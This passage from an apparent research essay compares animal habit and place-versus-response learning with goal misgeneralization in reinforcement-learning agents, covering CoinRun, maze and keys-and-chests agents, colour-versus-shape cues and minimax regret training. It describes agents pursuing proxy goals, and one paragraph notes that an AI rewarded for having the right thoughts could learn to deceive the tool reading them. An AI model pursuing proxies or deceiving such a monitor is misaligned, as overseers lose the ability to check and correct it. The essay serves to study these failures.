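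The agent-or-device test would probably also misclassify the response learner in the plus-maze. A rat that starts in the south, turns right and runs to the end of the east arm has taken the shortest route to that spot. Because every spot counts as a possible goal, the test would favour treating the rat as an agent that wants to reach the end of the east arm. But the devaluation results suggest that this rat is acting out of habit. A behaviour can pass either test and fail the other, because the agent-or-device test measures how efficiently a path leads somewhere, while outcome devaluation measures whether the behaviour depends on what the animal gets there.

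Another of their experiments comes closer to devaluation. An agent in a maze could collect keys and use each one to open a chest, but only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then reversed the ratio, so half the keys were worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

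Langosco and colleagues also found that an agent's actions can conflict with its own estimates of value. Their agents had an "actor", which selects actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. In CoinRun, the coin had always been beside the wall at the end of the level during training, and the critic's estimate was high near that wall whether or not the coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been heading for the place where the critic's estimate was highest, it would have stopped at the wall, but it went through in all 114 cases in which it got that far. Carr and Watson's rats also continued past the point where their run should have ended, though they ran into a solid wall.

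It is difficult to carry out a true devaluation test on such agents. The rat's brain receives signals about how full the rat is, but the simulated mouse receives only a picture of the maze. If the designers decide after training that cheese is worth nothing, the mouse cannot detect this, so it will behave exactly as before. It would fail the test even if its network contained a detailed representation of the cheese as a destination. The test would be informative only if the agent could observe a sign of the outcome's current value. The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues had such a sign in its past rewards, but still followed the anti-expert.

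### Is model-free learning the same as habit?

Many neuroscientists would expect such agents to behave out of habit because of how researchers trained them. Dolan and Dayan describe a standard pairing of model-based RL with goal-directed action and model-free RL with habit. Model-based methods use a learned model of the environment to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, then choose the sequence with the best result. If an animal that plans this way stops wanting cheese, any plan that ends in cheese immediately becomes less attractive. Model-free methods store a summary of how well each action has turned out in the past, but not which outcome made it good, so the summary stays the same until new experience corrects it.

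The simulated mouse was trained with a model-free algorithm, but a network trained this way can still learn to plan. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed did. It meets the first of Dolan and Dayan's conditions, since it uses information about where its actions lead, but it may not meet the second. Solving the puzzle was worth the same throughout training, so the network never needed to check whether a solution was still wanted.

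Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to calling habits "model-free" because he thinks the term wrongly suggests that a separate mechanism produces them. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he argues that the cortex is always modelling something, and that the thought of going to a shop for sweets and the thought of biting one's nails are both states of the same learned model of the world. In his view, a habit is a plan in which the person no longer needs to think of the consequences, because the thought of the action has become attractive in itself after many repetitions.

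This disagreement has little effect on how to interpret devaluation results, since both accounts predict that a habit will survive devaluation. It matters more for AI. If habits and plans need different mechanisms, researchers might prevent habits by choosing a different algorithm. If a single network can shift from one to the other, preventing habits depends less on the choice of algorithm and more on the training conditions.

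### The salt-deprived rats

Outcomes can also become more attractive, even a taste that rats had always hated. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, put 12 rats one at a time in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound. Soon afterwards, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The lever was only a signal, and pressing it did nothing. A different lever signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever.

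After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that create a strong appetite for salt, a state none of the rats had been in before. The next day, the salt lever came out, but no solution followed. The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, though they had not tasted the strong solution again.

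An animal that had only stored how well things turned out in the past should have kept away, because every experience with this lever had been unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula in which the pull of a cue is

r + log κ + γV

where r is the value learned from past experience, κ stands for the present state of the body, and γV is the discounted value of whatever follows. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −2 and salt deprivation raises κ to 50, the first two terms add up to about 1.9, and the cue becomes attractive without any further learning. Since the sugar lever's pull did not change, κ has to apply specifically to salt.

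The rats' pursuit of the levers also resembles a proxy goal more than the turning habit does. Rats came to seek out and chew a lever that only predicted sugar, much as the simulated mouse came to head for the upper right corner. But the rats' attraction to the salt lever depended on how much they needed salt, whereas the simulated mouse had no needs that could change its attraction to the corner.

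The experiment does not show that rats can work out what to do to get salt. Robinson and Berridge point out that in tasks where an action produces the salt, rats have often failed to adjust until they tasted it in the new state. Byrnes describes a similar failure in rats that Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead, and neither device delivered anything, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. So a rat can appear insensitive to an outcome's value because it has not yet learned that the value has changed. This is less of a concern in the experiments of Kosaki and colleagues, where the rats had just eaten their fill of the pellets.

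Byrnes suggests that timing explains much of the difference. The salt arrived the moment the signal ended, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap to drink. He supposes that fixed brain circuits respond to a prediction such as "salt is about to arrive" according to the body's needs, but that such predictions fade quickly when there are several steps before the outcome. In support, he cites a 1992 study by Balleine in which rats trained while hungry were tested when full. They still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap to the food, so the food's current value affected what they did near it but not what they did a few steps earlier. Byrnes allows that the salt result has other possible explanations, for example that the rats had been slightly short of salt at some point in their lives and learned from their mildly salty feed.

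A further experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) shows how easily the effect of a change in motivation can be mistaken for pursuit of a goal. Rats were trained in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. Pressing a lever opened the salt-water door for some rats and the plain-water door for the rest, while the other door opened by itself from time to time. The experimenters then made all the rats crave salt and disconnected the lever. Both groups pressed it equally often, so although the craving affected how much they pressed, they were apparently not pressing to get salt. Byrnes's explanation is that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which excited them, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on.

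The slower runs in Kosaki and colleagues' second experiment may have a similar cause. Perhaps the whole room reminded the rats of chocolate pellets, and rats that were full of chocolate were less eager to do anything there. The rats without a hippocampus did not slow down, which counts against this explanation unless the damage also kept them from connecting the room with the pellets. The explanation fits the first experiment less well, because a general loss of eagerness would not make a rat prefer one arm to the other.

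### Could designers install a goal in the same way?

Byrnes first wrote about the salt rats, in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), because they seemed to have a goal that fitted a situation they had never experienced. He asked how their genes could have produced this goal. Genes can build a circuit that detects a lack of salt, but they cannot contain a rule about metal levers, because each rat learns its concepts from experience and the genes don't specify which brain cells will represent a lever.

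Byrnes's preferred answer was that one part of the brain learns to interpret activity in the rest. Whenever the rat tastes salt, the taste trains a small predictor to recognise the brain activity that tends to come just before it. Later, the same activity occurs when the rat expects or imagines salt, and the predictor detects it. A fixed circuit can then reward the rat for starting to expect salt when its body lacks it. Byrnes proposed that AI designers might do something similar, by training an automatic tool to recognise what an agent was thinking about and rewarding the agent for thinking about the right things. This might give the agent a goal that still applied in situations outside its training.

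Readers raised several objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI alignment, rejected the claim that evolution had succeeded in installing its goal. Evolution selected rats only for passing on their genes, but rats have no concept of that and instead acquired a complicated set of other drives, including one for salt. On this view, the salt rats are an example of training for one thing and getting another. Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky was comparing evolution to an algorithm that trains a whole AI, while he himself was comparing the genes to a programmer who writes a fixed system for steering a part that learns. Both comparisons are reasonable, but Byrnes's answer depends on designers building AI with separate steering and learning parts, and the agents of Langosco and colleagues have no fixed steering system that reads their internal states.

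Adam Gleave, an AI researcher, questioned whether the behaviour was beyond ordinary RL. A model-based agent could do the same if it could use its reward function to calculate how good salt would be in the new state. Byrnes agreed and changed the essay to say so, but he doubted that a brain could evaluate hypothetical states this way, because its reward system consists of hormones, pain receptors and millions of cells. Many artificial agents could not do it either, because they learn to predict reward from the rewards they have already received. Later modelling supports Gleave's point that RL can account for such behaviour if designers build in the body's needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a standard RL agent with an added measure of bodily imbalance, which reproduces how need and taste interact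 in salt appetite. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* likewise models the value of salt as depending on the body's state, including states the animal has not experienced.

Another reader worried that the learning part of the brain might fool the predictor by producing the activity that earns reward even when no salt is coming. Byrnes later accepted that the two parts could end up competing. Each false alarm would give the predictor a chance to correct itself, but the learning part might still win. An AI rewarded for having the right thoughts could similarly learn to deceive the tool that reads them.

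Byrnes has since withdrawn his recommendation of the 2020 essay, which he says has "kernels of truth" among many mistakes. He had believed that pressing the lever triggered the salt spray, and he had called the rats' approach to it a foresighted plan. In fact the spray came regardless of what the rats did, so nibbling the lever could not have been a way of getting salt. His later account also implies a limit on the proposal for AI. The rats' built-in craving for salt seems to guide their behaviour when salt is only a moment away, but an AI designer would need a goal that also governed the many earlier steps.

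## Which cue wins when several predict the reward equally well?

A rat that always starts in the north of a maze and always eats in the west can rely on the food's location in the room or on the direction it turns, and every training run rewards both equally. In the 1940s, psychologists disputed whether rats rely by nature on location or on turns. The dispute ended when they noticed that the answer depended largely on the room where the rats were tested.

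### The experiments of 1946 and 1948

Tolman and colleagues considered three things a rat might learn when it finds food in a plus maze. It might learn to follow paths that look a certain way, such as those with a particular pattern of knotholes. It might learn to turn right at the junction. Or it might learn to go to the food's location, such as under the window or to the left of the radiator. They dismissed the first possibility because Honzik had found in 1936 that rats have difficulty steering by features of the maze itself. To compare the other two, they trained one group of rats to go to the same place each time (the place task) and another to make the same turn each time (the response task).

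Most of the response group had not managed ten errorless runs in a row after 72 trials. *An Application of Geometric Principles to the Place-Versus-Response Issue* (Williams, 1974) reports that every rat in the place group reached that standard in eight trials or fewer, presumably not counting the ten errorless runs themselves. Tolman and colleagues concluded that rats can learn both rules, but that heading for the goal is "simpler and more primitive" than turning right.

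Blodgett and McCutchan reached the opposite conclusion two years later with the dual-solution task. Their room looked the same on every side except for a reflective disc only ten inches across. When they moved the disc for the probe trial, most of the rats still made their usual turn. They wrote that, under these conditions, the rats were more strongly disposed to make a response than to go to a place.

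Approaching a single disc can itself be a stimulus-response habit of the kind Hull described, so rats that followed the disc would not have shown that they knew where the food was. Most rats did not follow it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rats can favor a learned turn over a single landmark, but poor evidence about whether they would favor it over the cues of a whole room.

The two experiments also used different methods. Tolman's group compared how fast rats learned two separate tasks, whereas Blodgett and McCutchan let rats learn both rules at once and then tested which one they followed when the rules conflicted. Rats could learn a rule quickly and still not follow it in such a test. Because both the room and the method differed, we can't tell from these two results which was responsible for the disagreement.

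### Furnished rooms and bare rooms

Later experiments suggested that the winning cue depends on what rats can see around the maze. *Place vs. Response Learning* cites seven papers from 1946 to 1955 for the finding that place learning dominates when rats can see many objects, and five from 1948 to 1955 for the finding that response learning dominates when they can see few or none. Blodgett and McCutchan's paper is in both lists. The pattern holds for both methods. In furnished rooms, rats learn the place task faster and also tend to choose the place arm on a probe trial, and in bare rooms both results are reversed.

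A 1948 experiment by Kendler and Gasser shows how strongly rats can favour the trained path when they have little to see. The rats learned to find food in a T-maze that the experimenters could convert into a fan of paths, in a room deliberately kept bare. The main light hung six feet above the junction, so it did not mark the direction of the food as the lamp in Tolman's sunburst maze had. When the fan of paths opened, about two thirds of the rats took the path that had led to food in training, and only 5.6% took the most direct path to where the food had been.

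Most of these comparisons are between laboratories that differed in many ways besides the objects in the room. Chang and Gold (2004) varied the objects directly and found that adding them around the maze slowed rats' learning of the response task. In this task the food moves from arm to arm, so the objects don't indicate which way to go. The rats still learned more slowly with the objects there, so they couldn't simply ignore them.

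*Place vs. Response Learning* suggests that the extra objects help the rat form a map, which then leads it back to the arm where it last ate. Alternatively, the rat may need time to learn that each extra object is useless. If the map is responsible, most errors should be returns to the arm that held food on the previous run, whereas a rat that is still learning which cues are useless should make less regular errors.

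### Restle's answer

Restle developed the second explanation into a general theory. He drew on Hunter and Honzik, who had held that rats run mazes by a mixture of sight, smell, hearing and the feel of their own movements. In his 1957 review, he wrote that "a rat in a maze will use all relevant cues" and that the importance of any kind of cue depends on how much relevant stimulation there is and on what the animal's senses can pick up. Things outside the maze are relevant only in the place task, while the feel of a turn and other cues from within the maze are relevant only in the response task.

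According to Williams, Restle also ranked the features of a room by how much they helped place learning. The rats' own cages came first, then windows and other objects in a well-lit room, then uneven lighting. This ranking offers a mundane explanation for the 1946 result. The rats' cages stood nearer to one side of the maze, which gave the place group a very strong cue to the food's location and the response group a strong distraction.

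Trabasso (1959), in *A Test of the Hypothesis of Additivity-of-Cues in a Two-Choice Discrimination Learning*, a thesis that Restle supervised, sets out the mathematics. Suppose a task has r relevant cues, which tell the animal where the reward is, and i irrelevant ones, which do not. The rate of learning is then the proportion of cues that are relevant:

θ = r / (r + i)

Two things happen on each trial. Of the relevant cues that do not yet favour the correct choice, a fraction θ comes to favour it. Of the irrelevant cues that still affect the animal, the same fraction θ drops out, which Restle called adaptation. The probability of a choice is the share of the remaining cues that favour it. For an animal that starts by guessing, the probability of being correct on trial n is

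p(n) = 1 − ½(1 − θ)^(n−1) / [θ + (1 − θ)^n]

This gives one half on the first trial and approaches 1 as training continues. As in Hull's formula for habit strength, each trial closes a constant fraction of a gap, but Restle's fraction depends on everything else the animal can perceive.

Suppose a furnished room provides six cues, the rat's own turn provides two, and two more cues are useless in both tasks. Six of the ten cues are relevant in the place task, so θ is 0.6, while only two are relevant in the response task, so θ is 0.2. Now suppose the experimenter removes all but one of the room cues.

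| Room | Task | Relevant cues | Irrelevant cues | θ | Correct on trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furnished | Place | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 98% |
| Furnished | Response | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 61% |
| Bare | Place | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 61% |
| Bare | Response | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 86% |

The same rat learns the place task faster in one room and the response task faster in the other. Chang and Gold's result also follows, because putting the objects back reduces θ for the response task from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the turn predicts the reward as reliably as before.

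In the dual-solution task, room cues and turn cues both predict the food, so the cues a well-trained rat still uses all favour the same arm. When the rat starts from the opposite side, the room cues and turn cues favour different arms. In the furnished room, six of the eight cues then favour the arm where the food was in training, and the model predicts that 75% of rats will enter it. In the bare room, only one of the three cues favours that arm, and the model predicts that 33% will enter it.

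A weakness of the theory is that nobody can count a rat's cues. If experimenters infer r and i from how fast rats learn, the formula fits any single result automatically. But the theory also predicts that the learning rates for two sets of relevant cues should add up when the total number of cues stays the same, and experiments can test this. In the furnished room, a rat that can use both room and turn should learn at a rate of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Restle checked the prediction against the data of Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews, whose groups of rats could use place, direction, turn or some combination of them. He also checked it against two other maze experiments. Trabasso points out that these checks came after the fact and used experiments that weren't designed for the purpose.

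Trabasso designed an experiment with people. Each person saw a row of the letters A, B, D, E and F, some in capitals and some in lower case, and had to answer X or O. For one group of 16, the correct answer depended only on whether the A was a capital. For a second group it depended only on the E, and for a third either letter gave the answer. The third group reached about 90% correct after roughly 28 trials. The group that had to use the A took 128 trials to reach that level, and the group that had to use the E was at about 73% when the experiment ended. Adding the learning rates of the two single-letter groups predicted a rate of 0.075 for the third group, close to the measured 0.070.

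This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The groups were small, so a moderately wrong prediction could easily have gone undetected. Trabasso also estimated the learning rates in two ways that should have given the same answer but did not, which may mean that people do not learn along the curve the theory describes. The experiment tested how much faster people learn with two good cues, but not which cue they follow when the two conflict.

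The theory doesn't account for some of rats' behavior. It predicts that the share of place choices on the probe trial in the furnished room rises from 50% towards 75% as training goes on, but in many experiments rats switched from place to response with more training. The theory also doesn't account for blocking, the failure to learn much about a new cue because an earlier one already predicts the reward.

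Animals may still learn the cue that loses. *Place versus response learning revisited* reports experiments on a maze with arms radiating from a centre, in which well-trained rats showed strong place learning and strong response learning when each was tested separately. A rat that enters the response arm may therefore know quite well where the food was, as many of Kosaki and colleagues' rats apparently did.

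Psychologists lost interest in the original question soon after Restle's review. According to a 1965 comment, few further studies had appeared and the question was unlikely to return in its old form. Decades later, neuroscientists took up the plus-maze again to study which parts of the brain support each strategy.

### What the learner notices

In Trabasso's experiment, the letter A outweighed the letter E even though both predicted the correct answer every time. Psychologists use "salience" to mean how readily a learner picks up a cue, regardless of how well the cue predicts reward. In Restle's model, a more salient cue counts as a larger number of cues.

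Salience depends on the species as well as the room. In a 1976 experiment by Olton and Samuelson, which Leising and Blaisdell describe, rats on a maze with eight baited arms entered an average of 7.9 different arms in their first eight choices. They avoided repeat visits by using objects in the room, not odour trails or small differences between the arms. Rats can learn to use cues inside a maze if they have to, so they can sense them, but they favour cues in the room when those are visible. Warren found in 1953 that when monkeys learned to tell objects apart, colour was a stronger cue than shape or size.

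### Colour or shape in a maze-running agent

Langosco and colleagues seem to have found the same preference in an artificial agent. They replaced the cheese in their mazes with a yellow line, which appeared in a different position each time. The line's colour and shape never changed, so both predicted the reward equally well. When they tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line, it generally went to the gem. An obvious explanation is that the image gives an object's colour directly, while a network has to learn to work out its shape.

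Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this explanation by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They first found that the original comparison was unfair. The software shrank each picture of the maze from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent received it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The gem and the line in training were also slightly different shades of yellow.

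To remove these differences, they drew new lines and gems in pure colours and used small 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values and the mazes it trains on. Each agent then took the same 1,000 tests. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

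The first agents behaved much like those of Langosco and colleagues. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, although several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. If the agents had been seeking yellow, changing the line from red to green should not have made them more likely to choose it.

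The agent receives the image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green without blue, so a yellow line is bright in both the red and green channels. An agent can find the line using either channel, and training favours neither. But an agent that relies on the green channel can hardly detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the red channel has the same difficulty with a green line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was largely a result of which channel the agent happened to rely on.

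Shape still seems to have some influence. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so relying on that channel alone would not lead an agent to choose the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also checked whether the agents that preferred a green line to a red one were the same ones that preferred the gem to the red line. They mostly were, but this accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to recognise lines.

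The background also affected which cue the agents preferred. The mazes' textured backgrounds were not equally bright in the three channels, which probably explains why red lines did worse than green ones at first. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on a black background, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. In a direct choice between a red line and a green line, the new agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. This resembles the effect of a room on a rat, since a different background produced agents with different preferences even though the researchers had not changed the reward or the object that earned it.

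Finally, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels. In one test, the agents chose between a white gem and a yellow line. Only one agent strongly preferred the white gem while remaining highly competent. So the supposed preference for colour almost disappeared when the competing line was still visible in two of the three channels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their mazes may have been too simple for the agents to learn a feature as general as shape, and that agents trained on richer images might really prefer one kind of feature to another. Pure colours are also rare in photographs. Still, the result is a reason not to explain an agent's choice in the experimenter's categories. The researchers used "colour" and "shape" to name what differed between the objects, just as plus-maze researchers used "place" and "response", though Whyte's rats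 turned out to be following a direction.

Rats with the same training also often split between the two arms of a plus-maze, much as the agents differed between seeds. But rats differ in their genes and past experiences, and an experimenter can seldom say why one turned left. The 100 agents had the same design and training procedure and differed only in their seed.

### Predictive features and available features

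Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared features that predicted the reward equally well, but in practice an unintended cue is often slightly less reliable than the intended one. For example, image classifiers have learned to label skin lesions malignant when there is a ruler in the photograph, presumably because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. A ruler is a less reliable sign of cancer than the lesion itself, but it is much easier to detect.

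*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity from its availability in networks that learn to sort artificial examples into two classes. Each example has a core feature, which is the intended basis for the decision, and a shortcut feature. Predictivity, ρ, is how reliably a feature indicates the class, where 0.5 is chance. Availability, α, is how strongly the researchers amplify the feature in the input. They can therefore make a feature easier to pick up without making it more informative.

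When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the more available one. Availability could also outweigh predictivity, which would not happen in a learner that judged features only by how predictive they were. When the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut had a lower one, the networks were still biased towards the shortcut if it was four times as available.

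The bias was stronger in networks with more layers and in networks with nonlinear units, whose output is not simply proportional to their input. Networks need layers and nonlinear units to compute anything complicated, so the preference for available features is not limited to crude networks.

Restle's model had already made learning depend on how much of each cue the learner receives, but it treats every cue as either relevant or irrelevant. In this model, an irrelevant cue slows learning and is eventually ignored, however conspicuous it is. In the experiments with networks, a conspicuous and fairly reliable feature still influenced the networks after training, even when a better one was present. These networks classified examples rather than earning rewards, so the result may not apply to a maze-running agent. However, Brown and Young's 2026 model of such agents includes a fitted matrix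 of saliences, based on the same principle that reliability alone does not determine what an agent will pursue.

### What a trainer can change

The surroundings are the easiest thing to change. Psychologists could turn a group of mostly response learners into mostly place learners by putting more objects around the maze, without changing the food or the route to it. A designer of AI agents can do much the same by changing backgrounds or making the intended target more conspicuous. These changes make the agent more likely to learn the intended goal, but they don't guarantee it. In the numerical example above, three times as many cues favour the place as favour the turn, and a quarter of the rats still enter the wrong arm. An agent that follows the proxy still earns full reward in every training run, so nothing forces it to stop.

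A rat's senses are fixed, but a designer can choose what an agent perceives. The maze-running agents received three colour channels at 64 × 64 pixels, and that choice helped determine what they pursued. A designer who wanted the agent to go by shape could give it greyscale images, in which a yellow object and a red one of the right brightness look the same. This works only if the designer already knows which unwanted cue to remove and the agent doesn't need that cue for anything else. A location such as the upper right corner is much harder to hide from an agent that must navigate a maze.

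Designers also choose a network's depth and its type of units, but usually to make the system capable. Making a network shallower to reduce its bias towards available features would probably remove some of the skills it was built to have. In practice, designers therefore have little more control over this bias than psychologists have over a rat's interest in the room.

Trainers can't control the effect of the random seed, but they can train many agents, test them all and keep one that follows the intended cue. Psychologists can't do this with animals because they can't make copies of the same rat. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train many agents because each took only 40 minutes. They point out that nobody could do this with the largest AI models, and with only a few training runs, behaviour that occurs in one agent out of 512 would very likely never appear.

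## Does varied training produce the intended rule?

The most direct way to train an animal on one rule rather than another is to include trials on which the two rules call for different choices, as Tolman's laboratory did in the place task by varying the starting point. An animal that follows the wrong rule on these trials misses the reward, whereas changing the objects in the room only makes that rule less attractive.

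### Varied starts in a water maze

In *Hippocampus-dependent place learning enables spatial flexibility in C57BL6/N mice*, Kleinknecht, Bedenk and colleagues (2012) trained mice with and without such trials. They filled a clear plus-maze with water and hid a small platform just below the surface, where a mouse could climb out. The mice could see a sink, a cabinet and some pipes in the room.

Each mouse swam six trials a day for five days under one of three protocols. The place and response protocols were Tolman's two tasks, with the start alternating irregularly between north and south. The platform stayed in the west in the place protocol, while a left turn always led to it in the response protocol. The free-choice protocol was the dual-solution task, with the start in the south and the platform in the west. At the end of the week, every mouse had a probe trial from the north with no platform.

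The experimenters counted a mouse as successful if it swam straight to the platform on at least five of the six trials on the last day. All 12 mice in the place protocol and all 12 in the free-choice protocol succeeded, as did nine of the 12 in the response protocol. On the probe, five of the free-choice mice went to the old location and seven repeated their turn. Almost all the place-trained mice went to the old location.

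So varied starts removed the ambiguity between place and turn. But the probe was easy for the place-trained mice, because they had already started from the north on half their training trials. It also didn't rule out Whyte's other possibilities, that the mice had learned to head west or to make a separate turn for each start.

In the second week, the experimenters moved the platform to the east for the place and free-choice protocols and made turning right the correct choice in the response protocol. They later trained new groups that switched protocols between the two weeks. Only mice that had succeeded in the first week went on to the second.

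| First week | Second week | Mice successful by the end of the second week |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Place | 12 of 12 |
| Free choice | Free choice | 12 of 12 |
| Response | Response | 2 of 9 |
| Response | Place | 5 of 6 |
| Response | Free choice | 6 of 6 |
| Place | Response | 2 of 7 |
| Free choice | Response | 3 of 8 |

Mice could relearn in the second week if a place strategy solved the new task, whatever they had learned in the first. If only a turn would solve it, most failed and kept swimming to where the platform used to be. Even after a third week of response training, only one mouse in each of the two groups that received it succeeded. Kleinknecht and colleagues conclude that mice can adapt to a new platform position through place learning but not through response learning.

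That may be too general. The room had many cues to navigate by, which on Restle's theory would be enough by itself to make the response task slow to learn. The experimenters did not repeat the test in a bare room, where the animals might have relearned the turning response more easily.

The change in the free-choice mice is harder to explain. After the second week, 11 of the 12 used a place strategy on the probe, going to the platform's location, although place and turn had still never disagreed in their training. Moving the platform had forced them to give up both old rules. The first probe may have contributed, since it had shown them once that the usual turn could fail from the north. No group spent a second week with the platform unmoved, so the extra training could also have had an effect.

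### When distinguishing trials fail to change the rule

Three mice in the response protocol failed in the first week but followed a consistent rule. They turned right into the wrong arm, turned around, and swam straight across to the platform in the opposite arm. This got them out of the water on every trial, only a little later than a left turn would have. Training therefore rewarded the intended rule more than theirs, but only slightly.

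Most mice with a damaged hippocampus failed even in training. Kleinknecht and colleagues trained 12 of them under the place protocol, and two succeeded in the first week and one in the second. Of the 11 mice that had a sham operation, 10 succeeded in the first week and all 11 in the second. Most of the damaged mice settled on one turn, so they were always right from one start and always wrong from the other. They could apparently tell the arms apart, because they turned back before the end of the wrong one. They kept making the same turn even though they were penalised for it in half of their 60 trials.

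Under the free-choice protocol, 11 of 13 mice with the same damage succeeded in the first week. Their training scores were nearly as good as those of intact mice, and the deficit became obvious only after the platform moved, when just five of them succeeded. Distinguishing trials are therefore useful even when they fail to teach the intended rule, because they reveal the failure during training.

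### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in agents trained by deep RL, and also tested the effect of varying the training. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which ends the level and earns the only reward, 10 points. The standard agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the far right. They became good at avoiding enemies in levels they had never seen, but nothing in the training distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end of the level. The agents misgeneralized consistently across ten random seeds.

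The researchers then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in 0 to 20% of the levels. Moving the coin in only 2% of levels greatly reduced how often an agent missed it and ran to the end, and moving it more often reduced this further.

To estimate how often an agent would hit the coin by accident, the researchers measured how often their agents would have run into an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin in training missed the visible coin less often than this comparison would predict. The coin apparently influenced them slightly, although they mostly ran past it.

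In the maze, moderate variation worked less well. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size between agents, from a single position to 16 squares across. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since a mouse that ran to the corner would often have missed the cheese in training.

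A likely explanation is that the wider region ruled out one proxy but left another. A mouse that heads for the upper right and then looks for cheese nearby would find it in every training maze without going far out of its way. Mini and colleagues examined a network trained with a 5 × 5 region, and it behaved roughly like this, since both the corner and nearby cheese attracted it.

Yet the same kind of training was enough in CoinRun. *coinrun videos*, a web page of recordings, shows an agent trained with the coin somewhere in the rightmost 20% of each level. It collected coins wherever they were, although it could have learned to run right and then look for the coin. An agent trained with the coin only at the very end ran there and stayed until time ran out, with no reward. Training on a small range of positions can therefore teach an agent the intended goal everywhere, depending on the task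 and the learner's inductive bias.

The keys-and-chests agent shows that an imperfect proxy can survive training. It trained on levels with few keys and was rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to pursue keys partly because collecting them is a less sparse goal, meaning that an agent makes progress on it more often. To correct this, a designer would have to include levels with more keys than chests, where time spent on surplus keys delays the reward. Moving the same few keys to new positions would rarely correct the problem.

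### Average reward and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough, by comparing two things that training can optimise. Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest expected value, which is the average reward over the training levels:

max over π of E[V(π; θ)], with levels θ drawn from the training distribution

Here π is a policy, V(π; θ) is its expected discounted reward in level θ, and E is the average. Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best reward any policy could get in a level and the reward this policy gets:

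G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the levels that are worst for it:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

G(π; Λ) is the average regret of the policy π on levels drawn from Λ, which can be any distribution. An imagined opponent can therefore choose the levels the policy handles worst, even if they would rarely occur otherwise.

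In practice, no training run finds the perfect policy, so the analysis treats any policy within a tolerance ε of the optimum as a possible result of training. Suppose a mouse heads for the corner of every maze, but the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes. The mouse loses 1 point in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is 0.01 points per maze. If ε is 0.02, this policy is a possible result of training.

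| Measure | Calculation | Result | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss with 1% distinguishing levels | 0.01 × 1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Average loss with 5% distinguishing levels | 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 | No |
| Worst-case regret, with either share | 1 | 1 | No |

Ordinary training, unlike minimax regret training, could leave this mouse's fault in place, because removing it would raise the average score by only 0.01 points. If designers then use the mouse in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere 90% of the time, it will lose 0.9 points per maze on average.

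The first theorem generalizes this. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the share after training, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy loses more than C. If α is no larger than ε, then at least one policy is within ε of the best average reward in training but afterwards pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than βC on average.

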